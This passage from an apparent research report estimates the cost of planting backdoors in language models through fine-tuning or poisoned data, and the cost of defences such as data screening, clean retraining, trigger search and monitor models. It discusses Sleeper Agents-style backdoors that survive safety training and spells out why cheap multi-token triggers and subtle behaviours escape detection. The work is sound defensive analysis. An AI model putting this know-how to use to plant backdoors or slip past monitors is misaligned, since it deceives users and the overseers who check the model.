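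The largest cost is probably the labour of preparing the data, setting up the software, finding out why runs fail and checking the result. At an assumed $50 an hour, one working day costs $400, as much as the 76-hour search. Two days cost $800, which would pay for more than 10,000 standard SFT runs, counting only their arithmetic. An attacker who already fine-tunes models for other purposes would need less time, and AI tools that write and run training code could reduce it further.

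### The data contributor's budget

An attacker who only contributes data avoids almost all of these costs and pays only for the poisoned examples and a way to get them into the victim's dataset.

For a simple backdoor that takes 90 poisoned examples, five minutes of work on each would come to 7.5 hours, or $375 at the same $50 an hour. Preference pairs would take longer. The cost of access is harder to estimate. Access may be free if a project accepts contributions from anyone, or it may take months of work if the attacker has to get a job with a data supplier.

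A contributor might still buy some compute to rehearse the attack on an open model, which would cost a few dollars for several small runs, including start-up and testing. A search like the one by Muhamed and colleagues would add about $400. The search could be worthwhile if each extra poisoned example were hard to insert or increased the risk of discovery, but the contributor would also need a model similar enough to the victim's for the results to carry over. A weight publisher, who can add poisoned examples freely, would gain less from it.

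### Which assumption matters most

The table starts from the standard job with full SFT, which costs 7.5 cents before rounding, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | New cost | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | $0.05 | 0.67 |
| H100 at $2 or $12 an hour | $0.03 or $0.20 | 0.46 or 2.7 |
| DPO instead of SFT | $0.20 | 2.7 |
| 3 epochs instead of 1 | $0.22 | 3 |
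| Effective throughput of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | $0.30 | 4 |
| 4,096 tokens per example | $0.64 | 8.5 |
| 70 billion parameters | $0.66 | 8.75 |
| 100,000 examples | $7.50 | 100 |
| 1,500 runs | $112 | 1,500 |
| Eight hours of labour at $50 an hour | $400 | 5,300 |

Labour affects the total most, followed by the number of runs and the amount of data. Switching from SFT to DPO adds 12 cents, about as much as paying the top rental price for the H100 adds. The choice of training method therefore has little effect on what a weight publisher spends on a small backdoor, unless one method needs many more trial runs or more expensive data.

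The choice between SFT and DPO matters more when several unfavourable assumptions apply at once. For the larger 70-billion-parameter job, at an effective throughput of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a price of $12 an hour, one run costs about $430 with SFT and $1,150 with DPO. The difference of about $720 is nearly the cost of two days of labour.

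## Which defences raise the attacker's cost, and which do not

Limits on compute would do almost nothing to stop backdoors, because planting one takes very little compute. Screening training data can make an attack much more expensive for a data contributor, but it doesn't affect a weight publisher, who trains in private. Defenders against a publisher have to remove the backdoor or detect its behaviour after release, which usually costs more than the attacker spent on training.

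### Would limiting compute help?

The argument against relying on compute limits is that a fine-tuning run costs little, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs barely grows with the size of the dataset, and anyone can rent the hardware. A government or cloud company therefore couldn't block these runs without also blocking ordinary fine-tuning.

The evidence for the low cost is strong. With supervised fine-tuning, the arithmetic in the standard job costs about 7 cents. The hourly price of an H100 would have to rise from $4.39 to about $59,000 for that to reach $1,000. If an attacker made ten attempts at a complicated backdoor, each with full fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, the arithmetic would cost only about $1.50.

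The claim about the number of examples is less certain because the evidence for it comes mainly from simple behaviours, but the case against compute limits hardly depends on it. An attacker who publishes weights can keep the dataset small whether or not the claim is true. An attacker who contributes data benefits from needing few examples but uses no compute, because the victim runs the training and has a legitimate reason to do so.

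The hardware needed to train small models is easy to get, but large models need hardware that is harder to get, so checks on people who rent large clusters could discourage some of the larger training runs. These checks wouldn't affect someone training an adapter at home on a consumer GPU.

An attack can be difficult even when the training takes little compute, because the attacker also needs access to a dataset or a way to distribute the model, and the backdoor has to survive later training. Uploading an adapter may require only an account, but getting examples into a company's private dataset may take months.

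The reply is right about where the difficulty lies. That is a reason to put effort into checking data, vetting published models and removing backdoors, but it doesn't make compute limits any more useful.

### How far the budgets fall below legal thresholds

Existing compute thresholds have a different purpose, to identify models capable enough to need regulation. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties. The European Commission's guidelines for providers (2025) also set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

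The guidelines also say that, as a rule of thumb, people who modify someone else's model become the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If they don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

For full supervised fine-tuning of a dense model, the number of parameters cancels out of the one-third rule:

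$$6 \cdot N \cdot D_{\text{new}} > \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 6 \cdot N \cdot D_{\text{original}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad D_{\text{new}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, D_{\text{original}}$$

Here D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so fine-tuning would have to use about 5 trillion to cross the threshold. The standard job uses 512,000 tokens, about one ten-millionth as many.

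The table shows how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each budget falls below three thresholds. The larger job is the one estimated earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, which was also originally trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Run | FLOP | Below a third of the original training | Below a third of 10²³ | Below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard job, SFT | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 7.0 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
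| Standard job, DPO | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ | 6.6 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Larger job, SFT | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Larger job, DPO | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 4.8 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

The lowest threshold is nearly 1,000 times the compute used by even the larger DPO job. Reaching it would take about 23,000 H100-hours and cost about $100,000. Repeated attempts wouldn't bring an attacker much closer, because for models without systemic risk the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. This leaves out discarded trial runs, since they produce other models.

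The one-third rule appears to be unchanged. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still included it in April 2026 and noted that most fine-tuning falls below the one-third threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026.

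The 10²⁵ threshold is more likely to change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to the same report. If the concern is that too many models will qualify, an update would presumably raise the threshold and leave fine-tuning even further below it.

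Lowering the one-third rule enough to cover the standard job would also cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model. It would do little to stop a dishonest publisher, because outside the systemic-risk category a provider's duties mainly concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and none of these requires a test for backdoors. A backdoor made below the threshold can still be unlawful under other laws, since the guidelines interpret only the AI Act.

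### Defences stated as a budget

Some researchers measure a defence by how much fine-tuning it can withstand. How much to test it against depends on the attacker's budget. One pass through 10,000 examples of 512 tokens costs about 75 cents on an 8-billion-parameter model, so a defence tested at that level may stop only a casual attempt. A community of volunteers trying to remove an open model's safeguards might spend $1 million, and a state might spend 1–10% of the cost of training the model from scratch.

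At late-2026 prices, $1 million buys about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half the compute used to train Llama-3.1-8B. Between 1% and 10% of that model's training compute would cost about $22,000 to $220,000. A safeguard built into the weights is unlikely to withstand budgets of this size, because the attacker could afford to retrain much of the model. Such a safeguard could still stop people with less money or skill.

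*Deep Ignorance* filters documents about certain biology that could be misused out of an open model's training data, rather than training the finished model to refuse questions. The aim is for the model to lack this knowledge and to stay ignorant even if someone fine-tunes it on the subject. The paper gives an unusually explicit budget for that fine-tuning of up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens.

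They searched the pretraining documents for about 6,000 technical terms. This search cleared about 92% of the documents and flagged the rest. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document. The weaker filter did the same for most of the training, but in a final phase on selected data it used a small language model to check flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

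The unfiltered model scored 43% on multiple-choice questions about the removed subject, and the filtered models scored 34–35%. Guessing would score 25%. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss of general ability.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. They made two passes through 24,453 documents on the subject, 305 million tokens in all, in batches of 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Two runs used full fine-tuning and two used adapters. At that batch size, 305 million tokens fill about 9,300 steps, so the stated budget of 10,000 steps is slightly rounded up or includes some padding.

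The filtered models resisted relearning throughout this training, while existing safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful subjects. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid it but had no such effect on the filtered models. But every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning on the subject with putting the relevant text in the prompt.

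One full fine-tuning attack takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6N rule, which is 8.8 GPU-hours, or about $46, at the throughput used here for an H200. The researchers report about 17 hours on two H200s for "these attacks". If the 17 hours covers a single run, that run cost about $180 and the GPUs ran at only about 10% of their peak speed. If it covers all four, each cost about $45 on average and the GPUs ran at about 35% of peak, which is closer to normal.

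The defence therefore withstood training that cost at most a few hundred dollars. The researchers concede that this is not much training, and that someone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle. The dataset they used came from a project that spent over $200,000 on datasets and test questions, more than 1,000 times the cost of the training.

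### What carries over to backdoors

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could relearn removed knowledge, but most backdoors redirect abilities the model already has. For example, a model that can write German needs no new knowledge to switch to it when a trigger appears. Ninety poisoned examples were enough to produce that behaviour. At the standard length, they would contain about 46,000 tokens, roughly 6,600 times fewer than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood.

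*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering probably works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Most backdoors are tendencies. Filtering could still limit the damage, because a backdoored model that complied with a dangerous request might lack the information needed to answer it.

Expensive data isn't an obstacle here either, because a simple backdoor needs so few poisoned examples. A claim that a model resists backdoors should still state the attacker's budget, giving the number of poisoned examples as well as the steps and tokens, because thousands of steps on mostly clean data could be a weak attack.

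Filtering cost the defenders much more than the simulated attack would cost an attacker. The researchers estimate that the classifier used 0.83% of the FLOP needed for training, but the complete filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half. Those 2,880 GPU-hours would cost about $12,600 at late-2026 prices and equal 18% of the 15,632 GPU-hours they give for training one model. Part of the gap between 0.83% and 18% may come from the keyword search, which runs on CPUs and adds almost nothing to the FLOP count. The cleaned data can be used to train many models, which spreads the cost.

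### Whether a backdoor survives safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. They trained models to write code with security flaws, or to send hostile replies, when a trigger was present. They then applied the usual safety methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it.

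The backdoors persisted, especially in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the developers' test prompts but kept the backdoor.

Later results are mixed. A backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived clean training. Sanderson and colleagues and Souly and colleagues planted backdoors through fine-tuning, and these weakened sharply after clean DPO or corrective examples. A backdoor's survival in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that backdoors will survive in another.

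Li and colleagues compared attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning under the same conditions. Defences designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, and their success also depended on the model's architecture and earlier safety training. Attacks transferred just as poorly between models. A backdoor designed to carry over from one language to another had worked almost perfectly on larger models in earlier research, but failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

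The need for a backdoor to survive therefore limits an attacker's chance of success more than it raises the cost of training. Even if a more durable backdoor took ten times as much training as the standard job, the compute would cost only 75 cents.

### What the defender's options cost

The table gives the cost of several defences for an 8-billion-parameter model, calculated with the same H100 price and throughput as the attacker's costs. Each example, each test prompt with its answer, and each sequence in a preference pair has 512 tokens.

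| Defence | FLOP | Cost of the arithmetic | Attackers it can work against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | $7.50 | Contributor, publisher |
| DPO on 42,537 clean pairs | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | $8.50 | Contributor, publisher |
| Screening 100,000 examples with an 8-billion-parameter model | 8.2 × 10¹⁷ | $2.50 | Contributor, service customer |
| Testing the finished model on 10,000 prompts | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | $0.25 | All three, if a test sets off the backdoor |
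| A second 8-billion-parameter model reading 1 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | $49 | All three, if the behaviour is recognisable |

**Further clean training** is available to developers with poisoned data and to anyone who downloads a model's weights. Almost any organisation can afford it, but checking whether it worked is harder, because defenders can't measure the attack success rate before and after without knowing the trigger.

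**Screening the data** is the option that most clearly raises an attacker's cost. Suppose a backdoor needs k poisoned examples and the screening catches a fraction r of them. The contributor must then supply

$$k_{\text{supplied}} = \frac{k}{1 - r}$$

For k = 90, if screening catches 90% of poisoned examples, the contributor must supply 900. At five minutes each and $50 an hour, the labour cost rises from $375 to $3,750. If screening catches 99%, the contributor needs 9,000 examples and $37,500 of labour, and must submit them all without anyone investigating why so many are suspicious.

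This calculation assumes that screening catches each poisoned example independently and with the same probability. Poisoned examples for one backdoor often resemble one another, so real screening might catch nearly all of them or almost none. The amount of screening also grows with the dataset, while the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs hardly changes. A defender who makes a dataset 100 times larger has 100 times as much data to screen and gains little protection from diluting the poisoned examples.

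Human review is much more expensive. At one minute per example and $50 an hour, reading 100,000 examples would cost about $83,000. A defender could have people check only what the software flags. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the clean examples, reviewing those would cost about $830.

The provider of a fine-tuning service can screen customers' uploads in the same way.

**Testing released weights** costs little per prompt, although 10,000 answers would cost about $2.60 at the generation speed Yao and colleagues measured, ten times the figure in the table. Whether the tests find a backdoor depends mostly on its trigger. If the trigger is a topic that comes up in one prompt in 1,000, then 3,000 random prompts have a 95% chance of including it, but someone still has to notice that the answer is wrong.

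A specific trigger phrase is far harder to find by chance. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token phrases. Running the model on every one, with no surrounding text, would take 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and cost about $1,600. Doing the same for three-token phrases would cost about $300 million. The extra token costs the attacker almost nothing, so testers need methods that narrow the search, such as examining the weights.

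A defender can avoid searching for a trigger by running a second model that reads the first one's inputs and outputs and raises an alarm when a triggered behaviour appears. For a service that handles a billion tokens a day, an 8-billion-parameter monitor would cost about $49 a day, or $18,000 a year. A 1-billion-parameter monitor would cost about $2,200 a year, but might miss more.

Using a second model to monitor the main model works best for behaviour that is plainly wrong, such as gibberish or instructions for causing harm. A slightly slanted answer or a subtle flaw in a program is harder to recognise. The monitor should come from a different source than the main model, because two models fine-tuned on the same poisoned data could share a backdoor. A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor every conversation, but people who download the weights have to set up and pay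 for a monitor themselves.
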